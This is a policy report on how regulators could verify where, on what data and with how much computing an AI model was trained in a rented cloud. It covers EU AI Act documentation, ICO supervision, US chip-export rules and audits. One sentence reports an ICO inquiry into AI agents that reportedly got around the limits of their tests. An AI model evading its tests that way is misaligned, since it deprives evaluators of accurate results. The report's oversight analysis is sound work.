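# Could a vendor-neutral evidence standard let regulators verify AI training in the cloud?

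## What a regulator needs to know about a hosted training run

Training a language model means feeding it large amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, after each batch so that its predictions improve. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks, and many developers rent the chips instead of buying them. The company that owns or operates the computers is the host, its customers are tenants, and the steps that turn a developer's data into a finished model on the host's computers form a hosted training pipeline. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes the cloud as a pool of equipment that serves many tenants at once. The host reassigns machines as demand shifts and meters their use.

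Regulators have reasons to examine a hosted training run, since privacy rules may confine some data to certain countries and the EU's AI Act sets the duties attached to a model partly by how much computing went into it. But most of what a regulator learns comes from the developer, the host or the chip maker. This report calls them vendors, meaning companies whose own product or conduct the evidence is about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that checking may have to begin with self-reporting, but that this cannot replace outside oversight. A common evidence standard would be an agreed set of records that a regulator could check in the same way whichever cloud, chip or developer was involved.

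### An example run

A firm rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a shared cloud in Frankfurt for 30 days, a total of 720,000 chip-hours. It trains a language model on patient records from a group of hospitals, and the records are not allowed to leave the EU.

To turn chip-hours into an amount of computing, the European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives this formula:

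C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak the run achieves. A study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre puts the H100's peak close to 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If U is 40%, the example run performs 1,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.0 × 10^24, operations. That is about ten times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as one indication that a model counts as general-purpose, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

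The 40% figure is an assumption. Language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of peak, according to the Joint Research Centre, so the same invoice could represent anywhere from about 5 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

### From upload to finished model

The firm first uploads the records to the host's storage, then converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage for Apertus, an open Swiss model. Its host was a public supercomputing centre, not a commercial cloud, but the system was shared and the steps are much the same. The tokenised text filled about 63 terabytes in about 2,800 files. A training job reads files like these, not the files the data owner delivered. Anyone who wants to trace a model back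 to a hospital's records therefore needs evidence about both the conversion and the training.

A scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns machines to them, then allocates chips to the firm. The developer usually supplies its software as a container, a package that holds the training program and most of what it depends on. On the Swiss system, the host's software added network libraries and chip drivers to each container as it started, so neither party alone determined what ran. The combined software also changed over time. The host patched Nvidia's driver to work around a fault that was crashing machines, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the successor model, records upgrades to both the operating system and the chip driver during the project.

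The job then gets its data from storage. On Amazon's managed training service, the default is to load the entire dataset when the job starts, though the customer can choose to stream it instead, according to AWS's *Model training*. Under the default, a storage log would show every file going to the machines, even if the training program didn't use every record in them.

While the job runs, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume after a failure. Apertus saved one every 250 iterations. Its largest run lasted roughly three months and consisted of many scheduler jobs, each resuming from the previous job's last checkpoint. What a developer calls one run may therefore appear in the host's records as dozens of jobs on changing sets of machines. At the end, the job writes the weights to storage as a model file, and they often go through further rounds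 of training before anyone uses them.

No single party sees all of this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with commercial hosts and the hosts' privacy policies to establish what hosts already record. The table combines those findings with the Swiss account and applies them to the example.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see |
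|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its code, data, settings, checkpoints and finished model | The exact machines; what the host's staff do |
| Host | Account and payment details, machines and hours, power draw, network traffic | The tenant's code, data and settings |
| Chip maker | Diagnostic data that a host or tenant shares with it | The run itself |
| Data owner (the hospitals) | The files it handed over | Later copies, conversions and uses |
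| Other tenants | Slowdowns on shared equipment | Whose job causes them |
| Regulator | Whatever the others hand over | The rest |

Hosts do not normally inspect a tenant's data, but this is largely a matter of policy. They control the machines, and Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of ‘Trust me, bro’?* points out that most data sits unencrypted in memory while a machine processes it. Tenants can reduce this exposure by using confidential computing, hardware isolation that keeps the host from reading their work. Coles and colleagues found that unrelated jobs on the shared storage slowed Apertus down, and that preparing the Apertus data slowed other users' jobs. Other tenants can therefore notice a large job without learning anything a regulator could use.

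### Four claims to check

Lists of what to verify differ depending on who will use them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) focuses on organisations that download a model and want to know how it was made. Its list covers the data, code, software environment, training settings, chip type and times of the run, but not where the run took place or who the customer was, and a regulator needs to know both. For a hosted run, the regulator has to verify four claims: where the computing took place, which data was read and by whom, how much computing was done and for whom, and which model resulted.

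"Where" covers the location of the chips, of the stored data and of the people who administer them, and these can differ. Mell and Grance note that a cloud customer generally does not know the exact location of its machines, though it may be able to specify a country or a data centre. The firm in the example may well be unable to vouch for the chips itself, and a developer who reports "Frankfurt" is mostly repeating what the host promised. A run can also have more than one location. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training one small language model across three supercomputers, LUMI in Finland, Snellius in the Netherlands and Frontier in the United States. Each site worked on its own part of the data, and the sites exchanged weights. A rule that keeps records in the EU would treat such a run differently from a rule that keeps training there.

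A regulator needs to know who administers the machines and from where, which is easy to overlook. Large cloud companies move support work between time zones to follow the working day, and Computer Weekly reports that a standard support contract opts the customer in. An engineer on another continent can then log in to machines whose chips and disks stay in Frankfurt. According to the law firm BCLP's *Updated EU data transfers guidance*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, treats remote access to personal data from outside the European Economic Area as making the data available there, even if a technician only views it on a screen. Who holds the encryption keys can matter as much as who has remote access. In TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer*, Cathal McCarthy of the software company Kore.ai says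 the mistake he sees almost everywhere is treating location as a stand-in for control.

On data, the firm may want to show that the job read the hospitals' approved files, while the regulator may care more that it read nothing else and that nobody else read the files. "By whom" covers the training job, the firm's staff, the host's administrators and any other program with access to the same storage.

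The host's billing records are fairly strong evidence of how much computing a tenant used, even if the tenant is dishonest. Heim and colleagues judge them difficult or impossible for customers to alter, whereas customers can fake much of the identity information they give. The host's evidence of whom the computing was for is therefore weaker. The account holder may be acting for someone else, and a developer can split its work among several accounts or hosts so that no single one has a record of the total. The Joint Research Centre also notes that when several processes run on one chip, current tools cannot measure each one's use separately.

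A regulator can cross-check the amount of computation used in training. Most language models take roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) per token to train. A model with 70 billion parameters that used 1.0 × 10^24 operations would have processed about 2.4 trillion tokens, which a regulator could compare with the dataset the firm declared. This check requires the model's size and the amount of data, which developers often treat as secret. Chip counts and hours are less sensitive, and a host can help confirm them.

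The last claim links the other three to a model that people use. Evidence about a run in Frankfurt is of little value if the firm can attach it to a model trained elsewhere. Further training complicates the link, because the model on the market may be several stages removed from the run's final checkpoint.

### Unaltered records and complete records

Most proposals for evidence use the same few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. If one character of the file changes, the fingerprint changes, and nobody can feasibly build a different file with the same fingerprint. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A commitment is a hash handed over early. For example, the firm can give the regulator the hash of its data list on the first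 day and keep the list confidential. If a dispute arises two years later, the firm produces the list and the regulator recomputes the hash to check that it matches.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that uses hashes and signatures. A developer submits a training job, the platform runs it and records hashes of the materials, and a verifier can later check that the data, run and model belong together. So far the prototype handles fairly simple models for tabular and image data.

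These tools let a regulator establish that a record is unaltered, but not that it is true or complete, meaning that nothing relevant was left out. A firm can hash an invented list of patients as easily as a real one, and whoever holds a signing key can sign a falsehood. If the Frankfurt firm ran a second job on its chips that read files it had no right to use, and kept no log of that job, the logs it handed over would still pass every check.

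Researchers treat declared and undeclared computing as separate problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence that the inspected party cannot tamper with, but does not cover how to prevent undeclared computing. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also distinguishes declared from undeclared training runs.

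A regulator can tell that something is missing from a declaration only by checking it against a total that someone else can vouch for. In compute accounting, if 1,000 chips were available for 720 hours, the declared jobs and idle time should add up to 720,000 chip-hours, and a shortfall needs an explanation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a hardware design that would use compute accounting to support negative claims, such as that certain operations did not take place, and rates the design as still needing research and development. Even with such a design, the total would cover only the chips that the regulator knows about.

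### Three senses of "vendor-neutral"

People use "vendor-neutral" to mean that a standard has an open format, that the regulator chooses its contents, or that its evidence doesn't rely on one vendor's word or keys. A standard can have any one of these properties without the others.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses an open format with public specifications, and anyone can check the signatures on its claims with freely available tools. But if the developer writes and signs a claim, a valid signature shows only that the developer made the claim, not that it is true.

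The Commission's computing estimate is an example of the regulator choosing the contents. The guidelines specify what to count and offer methods for counting it, but the provider makes the estimate, which must be accurate within 30% in the provider's own "best judgement". For the example run, 30% is about 3 × 10^23 operations. The Commission's list of sample models includes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, so the permitted error equals about four training runs of that size.

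Evidence that does not depend on one vendor's word or keys is the hardest to get. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* aims to provide it by observing the connection between the data centre and the outside world instead of the chips, whose maker the regulator would otherwise have to trust. This produces raw evidence, from which someone still has to work out whether the declared run was correct and lawful. A device that does this could also store its output in a format that only its manufacturer's software can read, or leave out information a privacy regulator asks for, such as which administrator opened the patient files.

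## What vendors tell regulators now: documents, answers and customer records

To find out how a company trained a model, the European Commission and the UK's data protection authority ask the developer. In the United States, an export rule that took effect in November 2026 expects sellers of advanced chips to find out whom a data centre serves, so the data centre has to find out who owns its customers. Each authority would see a different part of the Frankfurt run and would rely on a company with a stake in the answer for the information.

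### What the EU requires developers to write down

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data, follow EU copyright law and give information to companies that build on the model. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025).

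The technical documentation is the fullest of these records. The provider writes it, keeps it up to date and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the type and origin of the training data, the computing used, the training time and the energy consumed. The list does not include the location of the chips, the name of the host or the people with administrative access, so a provider can document its model fully without telling the AI Office where the training took place.

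The Commission could make some of these figures more exact. Article 53 empowers it to set methods for measuring computing and energy, to produce "comparable and verifiable documentation". A binding method could replace the 30% margin that the current guidelines allow. Different providers' figures would then be comparable, although each provider would still do its own measuring.

The Frankfurt firm's duties depend partly on how much computing it used. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports that the Commission's marker for a general-purpose model is training that uses more than 10^23 operations, provided the model can also generate language. The example run is well above that number of operations, but is a tenth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

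A regulator could establish this from the host's invoice alone. Even at 100% of the chips' peak speed, 720,000 chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10^24 operations, well short of 10^25. To stay below 10^23, the chips would have had to run at less than 4% of peak, so no plausible claim by the firm about its efficiency would change the result. But for a run with ten times as many chips, the usual range of 20% to 60% of peak gives anything from 5 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and the regulator would have to rely on the developer's own efficiency figure to tell whether the run crossed the upper threshold. The European Commission also relies on developers to come forward, since providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its answers to common questions about the Act.

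The firm might also fall outside these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the firm started from somebody else's model, the Commission would treat it as a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the benchmark for this at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original was an open model that took 10^25 operations to train, the firm's 10^24 would be only a tenth of that. A model that only assigns billing codes to patient files may also lack the "significant generality" in the Act's definition. Data protection law would apply in either case, but the AI Office would have little reason to ask for the firm's documentation.

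### The public summary of training data

Providers must write the data summary on a template that the Commission published in July 2025. According to WilmerHale, they describe the types of content they used, its sources and how they collected it, mostly in narrative form. In an announcement posted by Malta's data protection authority, the Commission said the summary should help copyright holders (IDPC, *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, 2025). The template is designed to supply the names of the main data collections, which a publisher needs to find out whether a model was trained on its books.

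A privacy regulator needs information that the template does not cover. It has no field for the country where the provider stored or processed the data, the machines that read it or the people who could open it. The Frankfurt firm could truthfully report that it used clinical records from a group of European hospitals under an agreement. This would still be true if an engineer on another continent had copied the files during a support session.

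The summary also describes collections of data, not the individual files that a training job reads. Without hashes or another file-level identifier, a regulator cannot match the description to the files the job loaded. A company that substantially modifies an existing model reports only the data it used for the modification. For a model trained in several stages, a regulator may therefore have to combine summaries from several companies, and these may not fit together.

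For much of the first year, the best-known developers published no summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed the five summaries they could find. Four passed, including the one for the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small teams of researchers and open-source developers managed to publish summaries, so the work involved is a poor excuse for large companies. They graded the summaries on quality, but would have needed the training files to check whether the summaries were true.

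### The first formal requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act.

The European Commission's text of *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider has already drawn up, or any further information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and state the fines for a false answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider's lawyers can reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for the reply. Although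 the Commission sets the questions, the provider chooses which of its records to answer from. The article covers only the provider and does not mention the host, which has the invoices and the machine records. Whether a regulator can demand those directly from the host is a separate legal question.

Article 91 also requires that the information requested be necessary for assessing compliance. The AI Act has no general rule that training must take place in a particular country, so a question about location alone could be hard to justify. Such a question is easier to justify for models with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires their providers to protect the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model. The Commission could then reasonably ask where the machines are and who can log in to them. The Frankfurt run is below the threshold at which that duty usually begins, even though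 its patient records are more sensitive than most of the data used to train larger models.

The Commission first used Article 91 within weeks. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the same number for the copyright and transparency requests alone, so the total is uncertain. Those requests went to companies that had neither published a data summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission had sent the letters by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported on them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. That date may come from a LinkedIn post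 that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, published that weekend.

In the transparency requests, the Commission told companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules and to supply the missing summaries. The safety requests concerned outside evaluations, monitoring after release and protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. When asked about physical security, a developer that rents its computers can only repeat what its cloud provider has told it.

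Regnier declined to name the recipients, saying that these were simple requests for information, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Confidentiality is normal at this stage, but it makes verification harder because a host or a hospital that could contradict a developer's answer will not know that the developer has given one.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and it is building its own secure test environments because it does not want to rely only on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In these environments, officials can examine how a finished model behaves and perhaps whether it reproduces training data, but they cannot learn from its behaviour which building it was trained in. The Commission has also opened a whistleblower channel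 for people who work with providers and a channel for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An engineer who knows about an undeclared job could give the AI Office more information than any of the documents, but regulators cannot rely on one coming forward.

Providers send their documents through EU SEND, a platform that protects the files' confidentiality, integrity and authenticity, according to European Commission guidance. The EU AI Office still has to judge whether the contents are true, and it may not have enough staff to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models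 by 2030.

### The UK's review of ten developers

The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, has supervised developers more closely than most regulators. It published the results of a two-year programme on 8 October 2026 (Burges Salmon, *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else*, 2026). The ICO chose 11 developers based on how likely they were to break the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk data. It paused its work with X.AI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. The other ten, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek, have all made changes or promised to.

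The programme relied heavily on what the developers supplied. The ICO chose its priorities using information from the developers and its own view of where the law was uncertain, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). It chose mostly topics that a company can address in documents: its legal grounds for using personal data, its privacy notices, and how it handles access requests and objections. The ICO's announcement describes supervision, commitments and continued monitoring, but does not mention any inspection of training data or machines. Much of what the developers promised was more documents, such as revised assessments and new privacy notices.

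This method works well when the fault is in the document itself, because a regulator can find it by reading. The ICO found phrases so vague that people could learn almost nothing from them, such as a statement that training data "may incidentally include personal data". It also found privacy information spread over several documents, and claims, backed by little evidence, that using personal data was necessary.

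But the ICO also found that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contain personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. A developer may say in good faith that its dataset contains no medical records and be wrong, because nobody has looked through several trillion words of text. Comparing the answer with the developer's other documents would not help, since they would contain the same mistake.

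The ICO responded by putting the burden of proof on developers. It considers that they are probably processing special category data, which includes information about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless they can demonstrate that their datasets contain none. That is a sensible presumption for text scraped from the web, but there is no common form for the evidence it requires. One developer might submit the results of a keyword search, another a hand-checked sample and a third the settings of its filter, and the ICO would have no easy way to compare them.

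The Frankfurt firm knows that it is using health data, so a privacy regulator would be more interested in whether patients' details remain in the finished model. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* reports that the ICO thinks this has to be decided case by case, by testing whether someone can use the model to single out a person, link records about the same person or extract the original data. A regulator with access to the model could run tests like these without relying on any record of the training. Even if the model passed, the tests would not show who had read the hospitals' files while it was being built.

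The ICO has contacted developers and their testing partners in a separate inquiry into AI agents that reportedly got around the limits of their tests, which lets it compare two accounts of the same event. For a training run, a regulator could similarly question the cloud host as well as the developer.

### The US rule on rented chips

US regulators have gone furthest in asking about a host's customers, for reasons of national security. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, took a first step in January 2026. It made some licences for chip exports to China conditional on the recipients screening their own customers for unauthorised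 remote access, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. A much broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to National Law Review (2026), the rule requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate Total Processing Performance. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China.

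Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a rating of a chip's speed, calculated by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, so the rating is the same. This fits the BIS rule of January 2026, which puts the H200, a chip with the H100's computing power and more memory, below 21,000.

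Each H100 counts for 15,832 TPP, so a customer crosses the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with its 758th chip. The Frankfurt firm's 1,000 H100s total 15,832,000 TPP, about a third over the threshold. If the firm belonged to a group headquartered in Shanghai, a supplier that knew this would need a US licence to send those chips to the host, even though the machines, staff and patient records were all in Germany.

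The American threshold is based on how much computing power a customer can use at one time, while the European ones are based on how much computing went into a model. A Chinese-owned customer could use 757 H100s indefinitely without crossing the American threshold. At 40% of peak performance, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, close to the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Another customer could cross the American threshold by renting 1,000 chips for one afternoon. A record that served both authorities would need to include the number and type of chips and the hours of use, because neither measure can be worked out from the other.

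Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the rule. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing resources or workloads. Two sites with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold if they worked on the same model. This is hard to detect if the sites belong to different hosts, because each host sees an ordinary customer with 400 chips and only the customer knows that the two jobs exchange weights. The law firms' summaries also leave unclear how to count several customers at one site. National Law Review refers to access for "a company", whereas Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to "companies". If a host rents 500 chips to each of two unrelated Chinese customers, the counting method could decide whether the host's supplier needs a licence.

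The rule also covers indirect access, so a customer cannot escape it by renting through an intermediary. To show that they did not know of a forbidden use, suppliers are expected to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed places. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) stresses that how the rule applies depends on the supplier's "knowledge". In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them.

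If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, this raises a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before it ships anything. Withholding chips is a stronger response to silence than fining the host afterwards. The host still has duties after delivery, and it must get authorisation from BIS if it later begins to provide restricted access with chips it already has. But by then the supplier has nothing left to withhold, and BIS has to learn of the change from the host or from someone else.

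BIS also receives some records routinely. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States. Anyone using the exception must file a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These delivery reports could help a regulator work out how many chips a facility should have, but they don't include which jobs the chips ran.

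The rule may not remain in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "remote access" and that BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it the authority to regulate this, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation.

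Evidence gathered under the rule is only as reliable as the host's knowledge of its customers. The host can take the required chip count from its billing records, but it often cannot check a customer's claim about who owns it. For example, a firm registered in Singapore may have a parent in the Cayman Islands whose owners appear on no public register, and the host will pass on whatever the firm has told it.

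### What penalties add to a statement

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access to its model or ignores the measures the Commission requests, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For firms with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is proportionally greatest for the smallest firms. It would be three quarters of annual sales for a start-up that sells €20 million a year.

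How much this deters a firm depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose the Frankfurt firm would lose a hospital contract worth €2 million if it admitted that files had left the EU. If it cared only about money and expected the maximum fine of €15 million, it would find lying profitable if it thought the chance of detection was below about 13% (2 divided by 15). Real firms also worry about their reputation and about fines under privacy law, and real fines are often below the maximum. Still, a regulator that reads only the firm's own documents would struggle to convince the firm that the chance of detection was even 13%.

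Penalties are more useful against carelessness. Article 101 covers negligence, so a provider risks a penalty if it signs an answer without asking its engineers whether it is true. A formal answer also commits the provider to one version of events, which the Commission can compare with a log, an invoice or a whistleblower's account that turns up years later. A penalty therefore makes a vendor's statement more credible when another record could contradict it.

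The threat of a fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act helps less when a model provider relies on somebody else's word. If a cloud host promised that only staff in the EU could reach the machines, and the provider repeated this in good faith, the answer may be false without anyone at the provider having been negligent. Article 101 applies to model providers, so the Commission cannot use it to fine a host that merely rents out chips. Even a complete answer also covers only what the Commission asked. If it asks which datasets a provider used to train a particular model, the provider does not have to mention another model that it trained on the same machines.

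### What a regulator cannot detect from documents

Regulators can catch a careless lie by comparing a firm's declaration with its cloud bill. Suppose the Frankfurt firm declared a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, and the host billed it for 720,000 chip-hours. At six operations per parameter per token, the declared training would take about 1.0 × 10^23 operations. The chips would have run at about 4% of peak, far below the usual range, and a regulator could reasonably ask what else they were used for.

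A careful firm would avoid the contradiction. Suppose it was billed for 720,000 chip-hours, used 648,000 of them at 44% of peak for its declared run of 1.0 × 10^24 operations, and used the other 72,000 for a second model. It could report a single run of 720,000 chip-hours at 40% of peak. Both efficiency figures are ordinary, and the invoice, the model's size and the number of tokens would all be consistent with that report. At 40% of peak, the hidden job would use about 1.0 × 10^23 operations, enough to reach the Commission's marker for a general-purpose model.

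Agreement between documents can also mislead when they share a source. To check the location of the Frankfurt run, a regulator might collect the firm's technical file, its contract with the hospitals and its rental agreement with the host, and find "Frankfurt" in all three. But the host would have written it in the rental agreement, and the firm would have copied it from there into the other two.

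## Third-party audits

When every document about a training run repeats the host's statement, a regulator can send an auditor to examine the underlying records. Auditors interview staff, inspect systems, test records at their source and report to people who cannot do this themselves. Cloud hosts already pay for yearly audits because their business customers expect them. Most of these audits cover how a host runs its systems in general, but a regulator asking about the Frankfurt run needs to know what happened on 30 particular days.

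### How an audit proceeds

The auditor and the client first agree on the scope, meaning the services, buildings and dates that the audit will cover. The Frankfurt host might include its storage service and its main data centre but leave out a new building that holds the firm's 1,000 chips. The audit could then be done correctly and still provide no evidence about the training run. The scope also determines whether the audit covers subcontractors. Many hosts lease space in a building that another company guards and powers. Under what accountants call the carve-out method, the host's auditor can leave that company's work to a separate report.

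The auditor then needs criteria for judging the host's conduct. "The host keeps customer data secure" is too vague to test, but an auditor can test whether a manager approves every administrator's session on a customer's machines before it begins. Auditors call this kind of safeguard a control. The auditor reads the host's procedure, follows a case or two from start to finish to see whether the design makes sense, and then tests whether staff followed the procedure.

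Auditors rarely have time to check every case, so they take samples. Suppose the host's administrators opened 4,000 sessions on customers' machines last year, and the auditor picks 60 at random. If managers had failed to approve 5% of all sessions, the auditor would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one unapproved session. But if an engineer abroad copied the hospitals' files during a single unapproved session, the auditor would have only a 1.5% chance (60 in 4,000) of picking it.

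An auditor who looked only at the Frankfurt run could do better with less work. If 40 of the 4,000 sessions involved the firm's machines, the auditor could read all 40.

Either method fails if the host never logged the session, because the auditor picks cases from the host's list. Auditors therefore test whether a list is complete by comparing it with other records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) apply this test to AI developers. The auditor obtains an inventory of every model the developer built or modified during the audit period and compares it with training job logs, code repositories and deployment systems before choosing a sample of models to examine.

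This check could expose the Frankfurt firm's hidden second model. The firm would have left the model out of the inventory, but its training job might still be in the logs. If the firm deleted the job from the logs, the remaining jobs would fall 72,000 chip-hours short of the host's bill. To hide the gap, the firm would also have to falsify the hours of its declared job. That is more work than writing one false figure in a declaration, and more employees would probably have to know.

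The auditor concludes with an opinion. An unqualified opinion means the host met the criteria in all material respects, a qualified opinion means it did so with stated exceptions, and an adverse opinion means it did not. An auditor who could not get enough evidence issues a disclaimer instead. Even an unqualified opinion gives only reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Two missing approvals in a sample of 60 might not change the opinion, so a regulator should also read the list of tests and their results.

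### SOC 2, ISO certificates and the cloud guidelines

SOC 2 is the report that business customers in the United States most often request from a cloud host. An accounting firm examines the host using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the host can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the host's controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. If the Frankfurt run took place in June, a Type 1 report dated 31 March would be weak evidence about it, and a Type 2 report for the whole year would be much better. If the Type 2 period ended on 31 May, the host might offer customers a "bridge letter",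 in which its own management states that nothing important has changed since. The regulator would then again be relying on the host's own statements about June.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits a company's management system and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company can leave out any of the standard's 93 reference controls if it justifies the omission. A customer usually sees the certificate and its scope but not the auditor's tests. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to how an organisation manages its AI systems.

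The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its guidelines for auditing AI companies in June 2026. The version for hosts, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, covers subjects including tenant isolation, logging and identity controls, and builds on the alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. The table compares how the four schemes treat three subjects that matter for the Frankfurt run.

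| Scheme | Tenant isolation | Logging | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls on access to systems and data | Monitoring for security problems | No required place, but the auditor can test a host's promise to keep data in a region |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Access rights and separation of networks | Creating, protecting and analysing logs | Physical security of sites, plus legal and contractual duties |
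| ISO/IEC 42001 | No dedicated control | Event logs, at least while an AI system is in use | A record of the computing resources behind an AI system |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with the older matrix | Separation of each tenant's access from other tenants' | Protecting and monitoring audit logs | A record of where the host processes and backs up data |

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide at which other stages to keep event logs, so a developer could hold a certificate without having logged its training runs in any detail. The Cloud Controls Matrix comes closest to what a privacy regulator needs on data location, because it covers where data is processed and backed up as well as where it is stored. An auditor would still be testing whether the host keeps a record of these locations and follows its own procedure, which would not establish, for example, where 1,000 chips were in June.

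Many of the tests in the host guidelines concern paperwork. For several controls, the auditor checks whether a policy exists, is adequate and was reviewed in the past year. Other tests are closer to what a regulator would want. For security metrics, for instance, the auditor confirms that the host measures access control, resource allocation and network boundaries, and checks whether unusual resource use by a tenant triggers a response. Auditors are also instructed to use professional judgement and adapt the procedures, so two competent auditors could test the same host differently, and a regulator could not directly compare their results.

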